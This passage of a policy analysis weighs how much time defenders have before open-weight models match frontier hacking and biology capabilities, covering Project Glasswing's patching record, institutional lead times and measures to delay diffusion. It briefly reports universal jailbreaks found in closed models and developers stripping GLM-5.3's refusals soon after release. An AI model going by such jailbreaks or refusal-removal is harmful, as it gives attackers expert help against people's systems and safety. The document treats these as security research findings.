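The second step involves choosing whether to stop people from attempting an attack, block the attacks they attempt, or limit the damage from those that succeed. For an attack on a power grid, the options might be better detection of intruders, AI tools that find and fix flaws, and backup power for hospitals. A hospital needs backup power whatever causes the blackout, so it can install it without waiting for anyone to assess a particular model.

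Carrying out the response is often the slowest step. Bernardi and colleagues note that society took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the harm. They give three reasons for such delays: too few people understand what to do, the responsible organisations lack money and skills, and some measures require several countries to cooperate.

One example of an early start is a competition to build AI systems that find and fix software flaws. DARPA, a US defence research agency, announced it in August 2023 and held the final two years later, eight months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

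### What Project Glasswing achieved

Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety evaluation with vetted security partners, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from DeepLearning.AI. If the release came on 28 August 2026, institutions had 143 days to prepare after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April, including 14 days from Z.ai's delay.

This was more than a month less than the shortest period Anthropic had suggested. At the launch, Logan Graham, who leads the company's frontier red team, said people should prepare for such abilities to be broadly available in "6, 12, 24 months", according to The News International's *Project Glasswing explained*.

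Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave the model to about 50 organisations, including Microsoft, Apple, Google and the Linux Foundation. After a month, most partners had each found hundreds of serious flaws, according to Anthropic's 22 May progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, more than ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6.

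Anthropic later extended the programme to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. Anthropic announced the expansion on 2 June, so the new organisations had less than three months with the model before anyone could download GLM-5.3. Everyone else knew about the danger but had to look for flaws with weaker models.

Anthropic also used its models to scan open-source projects for security flaws. The maintainers of these projects are often volunteers. Anthropic has published much more about what happened to these flaws than about the ones its partners found in their own software. For some flaws, one of six outside security firms first checks that the flaw is real, but Anthropic reports most of them to the project's maintainers without that check. The maintainers then have to write a fix, and users have to install it.

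| Date in 2026 | Possible flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 | 97 |
| Early September | 26,153 | About 2,300 | 421 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 | 629 |

The May figures for reports and patches come from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a message to a security mailing list. The September figures come from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026). The November figures come from the dashboard itself, where Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals.

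By the time attackers could download GLM-5.3, maintainers had therefore patched about 400 of these flaws, and Anthropic hadn't yet told them about most of the others. Anthropic says that human checking limits how fast it can report flaws. Several maintainers also told the company that they were short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

Between 22 May and 2 November, maintainers received about 149 reports a week and patched about 23. The number of reported but unpatched flaws tripled to about 4,460. At 23 a week, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch them all, even if Anthropic reported no more.

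The real backlog is probably smaller. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, so some may be false alarms. The maintainer of curl, a data-transfer program, assessed 34 reports from Anthropic's newer self-service scanner and found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and six were minor, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). Garrity also found that Claude rated 91.5 percent of a set of flaws as serious, while the software's maintainers rated 51.3 percent as serious.

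Outsiders disagree about how much the programme achieved. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update* that Anthropic had withheld details and that almost none of the flaws had been patched. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) found only 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, against 629 on the dashboard. Anthropic keeps the details of each flaw out of the ledger until a disclosure period ends, which may explain some of the difference.

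VulnCheck, which sells data on software flaws, also found that attackers had exploited only two of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. VulnCheck takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. That may be right, but the number would also be low if the programme had achieved its purpose, which was to get flaws fixed before attackers could use them.

The open-source figures probably make the programme look worse than it was, because they exclude flaws the partners fixed in their own products. In three weeks, companies used another Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic says they were faster than the open-source projects largely because they were fixing their own code. Five months was long enough for a company with paid engineers and control over its own updates to get a lot done, but much too short for volunteers. Even after a patch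 is released, a hospital isn't protected until it installs it.

Anthropic has since decided to give maintainers less time to fix serious flaws before it makes them public. The deadline had been 90 days, so a maintainer who received a report after 30 May still had time left when GLM-5.3's weights came out. From January 2027 it will be 30 days, according to Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026). The company's reason is that a flaw found by one model is increasingly likely to be found by another. By November, its ledger listed 1,654 duplicates.

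Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for flaws in other companies' software, will also shorten its 90-day deadline to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 days in January 2028 (Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs* (2026)). Companies can change rules like these within months, but they can't speed up every fix. Anthropic will still negotiate longer deadlines for flaws in critical infrastructure and other software that is hard to update.

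### How long laws and agencies take

| Institution | Starting point | Working powers | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Bill, January 2025 | In force, January 2026 | 1 year |
| UK AI Security Institute | Government announces a taskforce, April 2023 | Tests a leading model before release, June 2024 | 1 year 2 months |
| Illinois's audit law | Signed, July 2026 | Audits begin, 2028 | At least 1 year 5 months |
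| New York's RAISE Act | Bill, March 2025 | In force, January 2027 | 1 year 10 months |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | US proposal, December 1953 | Founding statute in force, July 1957 | 3 years 7 months |
| EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | European Commission's proposal, April 2021 | Commission can enforce them, August 2026 | 5 years 4 months |

The starting points differ, so small differences in the last column don't mean much. SB 53 looks quick partly because California had already debated a similar bill, which the governor vetoed in September 2024. Counting from that bill's introduction in February 2024, California took almost two years. The Illinois figure starts at the signature, so it leaves out the time spent drafting and passing the law.

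The EU's figure overstates how long its rules for general-purpose models took. The Commission's 2021 proposal didn't contain any, and negotiators wrote most of them after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Companies had to follow the rules from August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until August 2026, which is still three years and nine months after ChatGPT's release.

The UK government moved faster by having AISI test models with the developers' consent instead of passing a law. At first, AISI struggled to get that consent. Bernardi and colleagues noted in 2024 that it hadn't received frontier models before their release, reportedly in part because developers would have had to coordinate with similar institutes in several countries. In June of that year, Anthropic said it had given AISI Claude 3.5 Sonnet to test before release.

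The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) was established well before it could do much. It began inspections only in the early 1960s, and most countries accepted inspections of all their nuclear material only after the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. A similar agency for AI might also need years to hire inspectors and agree on what they may inspect.

The table also leaves out institutions that were never created. The Biological Weapons Convention, which bans these weapons, took effect in 1975 and still has no inspectorate. Any average based only on successes will therefore underestimate how long institutions take to build.

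### Defences against a biological attack

Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous pathogen. The main suppliers set up a group to do this voluntarily in 2009, and the US government published voluntary guidance the next year. In October 2023 President Biden ordered new rules under which federally funded researchers would have to buy from suppliers that screen their orders, and the White House published a framework for them in April 2024.

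In May 2025 President Trump ordered officials to replace the framework within 90 days, but the deadline passed without a replacement. Screening in the United States was still largely voluntary for suppliers fifteen years after the first guidance.

This happened during biology's adaptation buffer. OpenAI gave its "on the cusp" warning in February 2025. If the open-weight GLM-5.2 is past the older biology threshold, as its general ability suggests, that capability became widely available in June 2026. Defenders would then have had about 16 months, more than three times as long as they had for Mythos-level hacking. But several months into that period, the United States had weaker plans for DNA screening than at the start.

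Vaccines show how quickly people can work when most of the science already exists. Chinese scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first thoroughly tested vaccine less than 11 months later. The developers could draw on decades of research into messenger RNA and on earlier work on related coronaviruses. Governments and vaccine funders now want to cut the time for a new vaccine to 100 days. An engineered virus could spread widely in that time, and manufacturers would still have to make billions of doses.

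Vaccine factories need to exist before an outbreak, and their workers need practice. In 2012 the US government hired Emergent BioSolutions to keep vaccine capacity ready for an emergency. In 2021, workers at the company's Baltimore plant ruined up to 15 million doses of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine by contaminating the ingredients.

Toner suggests investing in a universal flu vaccine and in drugs that work against many viruses. Researchers can start on these without knowing which pathogen an attacker will choose, so they don't have to do all the work within the buffer for any particular model.

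### What has to start before the model appears

The best open-weight developers take about four to seven months to match a new level of hacking ability. That is long enough for a well-staffed company to carry out a patching programme, and for a testing agency that already exists to test a model. For example, CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.3 about five weeks after Z.ai announced the model.

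The time available is too short to put a law in place. If the usable time is five months, a legislature that works as fast as California's did on SB 53 has to start seven months before the danger becomes public. At the pace of New York's RAISE Act, it has to start 17 months before. Work on an agency that takes as long to set up as the IAEA did has to start more than three years before.

Institutions have more time before a 24th developer reaches Mythos Preview's level, perhaps around the end of 2028. A state that introduced a bill in December 2026 and moved at New York's pace would have a working law by October 2028. An international agency begun at the same time and built at the IAEA's pace would not open until mid-2030. Both comparisons are rough, because the 24th developer could easily reach that level a year earlier or several years later than estimated.

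Some deadlines for the next level of hacking ability are already close. OpenAI declared in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra had reached the company's Critical threshold. If an open-weight developer matches that model in four to seven months, the usable time will end between January and April 2027, although followers may take longer to match its ability to carry out sustained attacks. The RAISE Act and Anthropic's 30-day deadline both take effect on 1 January. The Illinois audits will come too late to help with that open-weight release.

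Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has said that its models can give expert help with new biological weapons. Governments that start now might still have laws, laboratories and screening in place before models can give such help.

A commentary in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, argues that governments should expect everyone to have a model like Mythos 5 on their own computer. It recommends spending less effort on guardrails and export bans and more on securing government and private systems, though it acknowledges this will be "a heavy lift". The advice makes sense for abilities that have already spread, but replacing old equipment in thousands of utilities and hospitals also takes years, so it is no quicker than passing a law.

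New dangers may also arrive before people have dealt with the old ones. If models cross a new threshold every six months and each response takes 20 months, governments will be working on three or four responses at once, often with the same few experts. Toner is pessimistic about society's chances if several new kinds of misuse arrive within a few years alongside economic and political upheaval.

### Would a crisis speed things up?

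Most of the times in the table come from periods when few people felt much urgency. Governments can move far faster after a disaster. The Chernobyl reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. By 26 September, countries had adopted a treaty that requires governments to notify other countries of nuclear accidents that could affect them, and it came into force a month later. The whole process took about six months, roughly the time an open-weight developer takes to catch up.

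The United States also built a large inspection agency within about a year of the 11 September 2001 attacks. Congress created the Transportation Security Administration that November, and a year later the agency employed tens of thousands of screeners at American airports.

These cases are evidence that the usual lead times aren't fixed. But the Chernobyl treaty only required governments to share information, and the IAEA already existed, so it could host the talks and offer guidelines on reporting accidents that negotiators could adapt. A treaty on the safety of nuclear power plants themselves didn't come into force until 1996. Airport screeners need only a few weeks of training, but far fewer people can test a frontier model for dangerous abilities, and AI companies compete to hire them.

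Sometimes a crisis doesn't help countries build an institution. Countries had spent more than six years negotiating inspections for the Biological Weapons Convention when the United States rejected the draft in July 2001. That autumn somebody mailed anthrax to American politicians and journalists, killing five people. In December the US government proposed ending the negotiating group's mandate.

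Financial regulation falls in between. The investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, Congress passed its main reform law in July 2010, and banks didn't have to comply with one of the law's central limits on trading until 2015. The law probably wouldn't have passed without the crisis, but writing the detailed rules still took years.

A crisis is most useful when someone has already prepared a draft law, an agency or a vaccine design. It also tends to come too late for this problem. If the first disaster involves an open-weight model, the model is already widely available, and even a treaty completed in six months can't recall it, though it might slow the spread of the next capability.

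### Institutions that assume a few developers

Testing before release depends heavily on there being only a few developers. SecureBio had 18 days with GPT-6.2 Astra before it delivered its final report. Suppose each developer releases four important models a year and each model needs 18 days of testing. One team would need 216 days to test the models of three developers. Testing the models of 24 developers would take 1,728 days, or five teams working nearly every day of the year. The teams would also need consent from all 24 companies, some in countries whose governments don't want foreign testers involved.

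Regulators face similar growth. The EU's rules for models with "systemic risk" start at 10^25 FLOP of training compute. If Kumar and Manning's forecast is right, about 165 models will be above that threshold by the end of 2028, perhaps from as many as 60 developers. The Commission could raise the threshold to keep the number manageable, but some dangerous models would then fall below it as training gets more efficient. Audit laws like the one in Illinois will also require many more qualified auditors.

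As Fasano and colleagues describe it, Project Glasswing gave defenders a head start because one company had the strongest model and chose who could use it. With 24 developers at a similar level, defenders lose that head start as soon as one developer publishes its model's weights.

Developers would also have to change how they report flaws. If 24 developers scan the same open-source projects, the volunteers who maintain them could receive many reports of the same flaw from companies that don't know what the others have reported. Developers would need a shared list so that each maintainer gets one report of each flaw and, ideally, one tested fix.

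Other defences work the same way however many developers there are. A DNA supplier can check an order without knowing which model the customer used, and a patched server is equally safe from the first developer's model and the 24th's. These defences are slow to build, but governments won't have to redesign them each time another company catches up.

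## Can the time be lengthened?

Toner describes two ways to lengthen an adaptation buffer. Developers and governments can delay the date when a capability becomes widely available, or researchers can forecast it earlier so that people start preparing sooner. Most proposals are about delay.

Some of these proposals would make it more expensive for followers to catch up. The formula for a follower's wait gives a rough idea of how much time that buys. If the cost of reaching a capability falls by a factor of g each year and a measure multiplies the follower's cost by m, the extra delay in years is

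ln(m) / ln(g)

| Follower's cost multiplied by (m) | Delay in months at g = 3 | At g = 6 | At g = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 4.4 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 7.6 | 4.6 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 17.6 | 10.8 | 7.0 |
| 10 | 25.2 | 15.4 | 10.0 |

The delay is the same for rich and poor followers. It is modest because falling training costs soon cancel out the increase. But even three months would be useful, because defenders had less than five months between the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview and the open release of a similar model.

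### Staged access

Under staged access, a company gives a new model to vetted users first and to others later or never. OpenAI and Anthropic require organisations to register before using their strongest hacking models, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Staged access gives defenders a head start and deprives other developers of outputs to train on.

There is little sign that restricting access to a model slows other developers much. Z.ai nearly matched Mythos Preview on one hacking test within months, presumably without access to it. Z.ai might have been faster with access, but nobody can tell by how much.

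Staged access also depends on the safeguards in the version that everyone else gets. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the nonprofit Far.ai found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, prompts that defeat a model's safeguards on many kinds of request, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. The article adds that a company can at least fix a closed model after such a discovery.

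The main drawback of restricting a model is that some defenders can't use it. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face used the open-weight GLM-5.2 to help defend itself. A company that restricts a model also loses sales and has to decide who counts as a defender. These drawbacks are smaller in biology, because far fewer people need the model for defence.

### Stronger protection of weights

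*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) urges governments to prioritize protecting the weights of the most advanced models. (Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang later took charge of Meta's AI models.) They consider it easier to patch known flaws in a company's computers than to stop insiders from leaking weights or to add security without making researchers much less productive.

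Security can't hold a capability back for longer than other developers need to reach it on their own. Suppose thieves have a 2 percent chance each month of stealing a leader's weights and would publish them at once. If an open-weight developer will match the model in five months, the chance that the theft comes first is about 10 percent. Perfect security would therefore delay public access to the capability by only about a week on average.

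If other developers take three years to match the model, the chance that someone steals it first rises to about 52 percent, and perfect security delays the open release by about ten months on average. Protecting weights therefore helps most with capabilities that spread slowly, which may include expert help with new biological weapons. The 2 percent monthly chance of theft is an invented figure, and a state that stole a model would probably keep it to itself.

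### Limits on distillation

Companies can try to stop other developers from training on their models' outputs, a practice called distillation. They can ban accounts that collect suspiciously large amounts of text, check customers' identities, or hide the written reasoning that a model produces before it answers. If distillation halves a follower's cost, stopping it completely would add three to eight months.

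AI companies are unlikely to stop distillation completely. If MiniMax did collect 100 billion tokens of Claude's output, Anthropic would have had to block more than 96 percent of them to leave MiniMax with too few to distil a model like DeepSeek's R1. A developer can also distil an open-weight model without anyone noticing, so limits on distillation protect only the abilities that no open-weight model has yet.

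A November 2026 report by two US House committees recommends cracking down on distillation (Uren 2026, *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War*). Some of the burden would fall on honest customers, because identity checks are a nuisance for small firms and users have more trouble finding a model's mistakes when they can't see its reasoning.

### Chip export controls

American controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can train on. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports US treasury secretary Scott Bessent as saying that the most advanced chip China can buy, with a licence, is Nvidia's second-tier H200. On 16 November the Commerce Department also moved to stop Chinese firms from using better chips in other countries' data centres. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the new rule requires licences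 for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States.

Toner thinks such controls are useless for stopping someone from stacking eight chips in a basement but a more realistic way to limit who can build the largest computing clusters. They may therefore delay a Chinese developer's next frontier model, but they do little to stop people from running GLM-5.3 and nothing to slow followers in countries that can freely buy the best chips.

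Nobody appears to have measured how much delay the controls cause. The lag in hacking that AISI measured shrank while controls were in force, but it might have shrunk more without them. Z.ai also went from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 through post-training alone, which needs fewer chips than training a new model. If controls raise Chinese developers' costs by half, the formula gives a delay of about two to four months.

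Bessent said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips, and guessed that it was "probably many years behind". If he is right, controls will keep working for some time, but they also encourage China to close that gap. China may also retaliate. It threatened countermeasures after the November rule, and it has some control over American supplies of gallium, germanium and antimony, as The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* explains. Smuggling also weakens the controls. According to the headline of Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026), Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has admitted to the US Senate that smugglers moved some of the company's chips.

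### Testing before an open-weight release

Before developers publish a model's weights, they can still change the model or decide not to release it. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3 for about two weeks to test it and strengthen its safeguards. In its description of the model, the company reports that hacking ability developed faster than expected during post-training.

The work on safeguards achieved very little. Within days of the release, several developers had published versions with weakened refusals. Anthropic made its own version, and its refusal rate fell from above 90 percent to about 2 or 3 percent on two of three sets of harmful requests, according to Kumari. CAISI had already warned about this when it assessed GLM-5.2, even though that model seemed to resist hostile prompts better than other Chinese open-weight models.

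The two weeks were slightly more useful as extra time for patching. Open-source maintainers were fixing the flaws that Anthropic reported at a rate of about 46 every two weeks. Z.ai says it used GLM-5.3 to find 2,436 flaws in 269 software projects, and it rated 1,097 of them as medium to high severity. The source is ilSoftware.it's *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI* (2026), which notes that nobody has independently certified Z.ai's results.

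Accounts of the licence differ. ilSoftware.it describes a clause that requires some large companies to pass a Z.ai security review before they offer the model to customers, while *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes an ordinary MIT licence, which has no such condition. A review might make hosting companies more careful, but criminals who run the model themselves can ignore the requirement.

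A longer delay would have gained Z.ai time only until another company released an equally capable model. Z.ai led other open-weight developers in August, but nobody knows how long that lead would have lasted. If it had waited six months, it might have gained only two or three months and lost most of its customers. A rule that applied to every open-weight developer near the frontier would avoid this problem.

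### Filtering training data

Developers can also leave dangerous material out of a model's training data. Someone who later removes the model's refusals will then find less of that dangerous knowledge in it.

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on text filtered to remove dangerous information about biology, then tried to teach them the missing material. The models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of that material, and the filtering did little harm to their other abilities. But the models could still use dangerous information in the prompt, so an attacker with the right papers could supply what was missing.

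These models were tiny by 2026 standards. A well-funded group could also train on much more text than the researchers did. Distilling a model like R1, for example, takes about 13 times as many tokens. Filtering would probably stop amateurs for longer than it would stop a state. The drawback is that legitimate biologists would need another source for the missing knowledge.

Filtering is much less promising against hacking. A model that can repair code has most of the skills needed to attack it, and developers can't remove those skills without ruining the product.

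### A slowdown by the leaders alone

The leading companies could also develop their next models more slowly. How this would affect warning time depends on when they slow down and how much their followers rely on them.

Suppose the leader will cross a new threshold in 12 months, and the best follower, which publishes its weights, is five months behind. The leader then pauses for three months. Let f be the number of months the follower loses for each month of the leader's pause. If the follower works independently, f = 0. If it can't advance without the leader's outputs or methods, f = 1. The follower crosses the threshold at month 17 + 3f.

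| Leader's pause | f | Leader crosses (month) | Follower crosses (month) | Months between |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 12 | 17 | 5 |
| Before crossing | 0 | 15 | 17 | 2 |
| Before crossing | 0.5 | 15 | 18.5 | 3.5 |
| Before crossing | 1 | 15 | 20 | 5 |
| After crossing | 0 | 12 | 17 | 5 |
| After crossing | 0.5 | 12 | 18.5 | 6.5 |
| After crossing | 1 | 12 | 20 | 8 |

A pause before the crossing adds three months in which nobody has the capability, but it also shortens the warning unless the follower is completely dependent. If the pause lasts more than five months and f = 0, the follower crosses first, at month 17, and there is no warning if it publishes its model immediately.

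In this example, the follower's date depends on f and the length of the pause, not on when the pause happens, so defenders have the same number of months before the open release. With a later pause, they spend more of those months knowing that the danger is real, and perhaps using the leader's model to look for flaws. This advantage is smaller if they are willing to act on a good forecast, which is Toner's other way of lengthening the buffer. An early pause is safer if the main worry is that someone will steal or misuse the leader's own model.

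The value of f probably changes once the leader has crossed, because the follower is then trying to match a model that already exists. Stopping work on the successor doesn't slow the follower unless the leader also withholds the existing model and keeps its methods secret. A company that pauses training but keeps selling its dangerous model should expect f to be close to zero. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, but Z.ai's quick progress suggests that f was still fairly low for hacking. It could be higher in biology, where followers have less commercial reason to do the work themselves.

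Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the closest followers would also stop, and it might take a couple of years for a developer elsewhere to catch up. They are mainly worried about AI that far surpasses people, but developers outside a pause meant to prevent misuse could catch up in the same way.

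One proposed worldwide agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and monitor those above 10^22. Anyone with more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would take about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP.

The limit would be much weaker against developers who start from someone else's weights. The same 16 chips could train Alibaba's 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on another 4 billion tokens in two or three days. If only the new training counted, this run would fall well below the monitoring threshold. Scher and colleagues would also restrict research into better training methods, partly because limits on computing become less effective as methods improve. They accept that the agreement would sacrifice useful AI capabilities and America's lead, and that the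 political will for it doesn't exist.

*We Must Pace the Frontier*, a September 2026 essay by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, is less drastic. It proposes putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first unilaterally. Evaluators don't slow companies down, but they could lengthen the usable time if they publicize a danger that the company would otherwise have kept private.

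If only American companies agreed to pause before developing the next dangerous ability, they could postpone it, but Chinese developers are only months behind, so defenders would probably get less warning before an open-weight model had it too. The same applies to the slowdown proposed in the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, unless it includes companies such as Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek. Neither proposal would do much to delay a 24th developer from reaching Mythos Preview's level, because later developers can already learn from GLM-5.3.

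Bessent has argued almost the reverse, that American companies must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The table partly supports him, since a longer lead gives more warning. But the lead helps only if those companies let defenders use it, and racing to extend it also brings the next danger sooner.

### Restriction or resilience?

Hendrycks and colleagues want to keep dangerous AI away from "rogue actors", meaning terrorist groups and small pariah states. They think every country, including America's rivals, has an interest in this. They base their proposal on the controls for uranium and chemical weapon ingredients. Governments would track advanced chips from shipment to disposal, helped by location features built into the chips. They would also protect model weights and encourage companies to detect and block misuse, much as DNA suppliers refuse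 orders for known pathogens.

Toner agrees that terrorists with such models could cause a catastrophe, but she thinks indefinite restriction would be "ineffective and freedom-damaging". She writes that an ability that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a gaming chip only a couple of years later. She would put the effort into defences instead.

The two sides disagree less about short delays. Toner supports limited restrictions that delay wide availability, and she values the current practice of keeping new frontier models private for a while. When she presses supporters of nonproliferation, many turn out to want a delay of a year or two. The main disagreement is over indefinite restrictions, which she reads Hendrycks and colleagues as wanting.

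Companies that make or use open-weight models object even to some short delays. Earlier in 2026, Jensen Huang warned the US government against "premature restrictions" in a letter that Microsoft, Palantir and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz also signed, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang’s return to Nvidia brings open-weight AI debate to forefront*. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token as Chinese ones, and Airbnb told the House committees that closed models offered it "limited flexibility". Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more.

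The companies on both sides of this debate have a financial interest in it. Open-weight models increase demand for Nvidia's chips, while Anthropic, which refused to sign Huang's letter, earns its money from closed models. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a safety nonprofit, thinks Delangue overstates the benefit to defenders, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, while a hospital can't adapt that quickly.

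Toner has mostly been right about hacking so far. Restriction has already failed at Mythos Preview's level, and trying to withdraw GLM-5.3 now would hurt defenders more than criminals, who would keep their copies. The case for openness is also strongest for hacking, because so many people have software to defend. A few months' restriction still makes sense for abilities that only closed models have, such as those OpenAI rates Critical. It gives the owners of important systems time to find and fix flaws, provided they have access to a strong model. Permanent restriction looks hopeless, because every company that improves its programming models is moving towards the same ability.

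The case for restriction is stronger in biology. Defenders gain little from an open release, and vaccines and disease monitoring take years to build, so extra time is worth more. Amodei objected to Huang's letter partly because he fears that a sufficiently capable open-weight model could help people spread infectious diseases with publicly available materials. Filtering may also work better for biology than for hacking, and few customers would miss the most dangerous knowledge.

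But the buffer in biology may be shorter than these advantages suggest. SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both biology and hacking tasks. It also refused none of the dual-use biology tasks it was given, which could serve either medicine or weapons. These tests were run on a computer, so they don't show that the model can help a novice in a laboratory. But they suggest that by the time a closed model can give that help, an open-weight developer might be close behind.

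Controls on materials can resolve part of the dispute, because an attacker still needs DNA and a laboratory however cheap the model becomes. DNA screening restricts access, as Hendrycks and colleagues want, and is also one of Toner's examples of a defence.

### What policy covers in December 2026

Six American companies have signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI. The White House was considering turning the accord into binding rules, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (2026). On 3 December, officials and the companies agreed that the companies would hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, as CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports. The companies must also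 announce a plan by the end of December for technical controls in areas including hacking and biology.

The accord covers Meta and Nvidia, which have both released open-weight models, but no Chinese developer has signed it. Much of it concerns models that behave in unexpected ways, and none of the announced commitments sets a level of danger above which a company must keep its weights private.

The government's testing programme excludes open-weight models for now. An order that President Trump signed in June lets the government examine certain models up to 30 days before release. In August the White House told companies that the testing would cover only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, and that submission would be voluntary. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, attributes this to unnamed sources. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and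 Haslett reported the same exemption in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (2026). Open-weight models may be tested later if their abilities improve sharply.

This is backwards for preventing misuse, because if testers find a problem after release, a developer can restrict a closed model but can't recall an open-weight one.

The administration's other measures on open-weight models are mostly about competition with China. It supports American open-weight developers and is considering making companies disclose their use of Chinese models. The Department of Homeland Security has also ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). Two House committee chairs want a wider ban for agencies and their contractors, and they want American open-weight companies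 to get more computing power. A ban on official use may protect government data, but it doesn't stop a criminal from downloading the same model. Extra computing power could even increase the number of developers with dangerously capable models.

China could order Z.ai or DeepSeek to delay a release, so talks between the American and Chinese governments matter more for open-weight models than anything American companies sign. In September the two countries agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI risks and set up a channel for reporting incidents (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). Before their leaders met in Shenzhen in November, Bessent said he expected the countries to share good practice on testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Afterwards he announced that they had agreed to keep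 humans involved in military decisions.

Neither government has announced any limit on publishing weights. Xi Jinping has endorsed open-weight models while stressing human control over AI. Graham Webster of Stanford University says China's rules focus more on political content and social stability than on catastrophic misuse.

The EU has the strongest legal powers. Its AI Act applies to foreign companies that offer models in Europe. Developers of models in the "systemic risk" class must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act exempts many open-source models from some paperwork, but not those in this class. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break these rules and to make them restrict or withdraw a model.

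GLM-5.3 may not be above the 10^25 FLOP cutoff for that class. ilSoftware.it reports that GLM-5.3 uses about 40 billion parameters at a time, and a model of that size passes the cutoff only after training on about 42 trillion tokens. If Z.ai used fewer, the strictest rules apply only if the Commission decides that the model's abilities match those of models above the cutoff. The Commission could then order Z.ai and European hosting companies to stop offering GLM-5.3, but people who had already downloaded the weights could keep using them.
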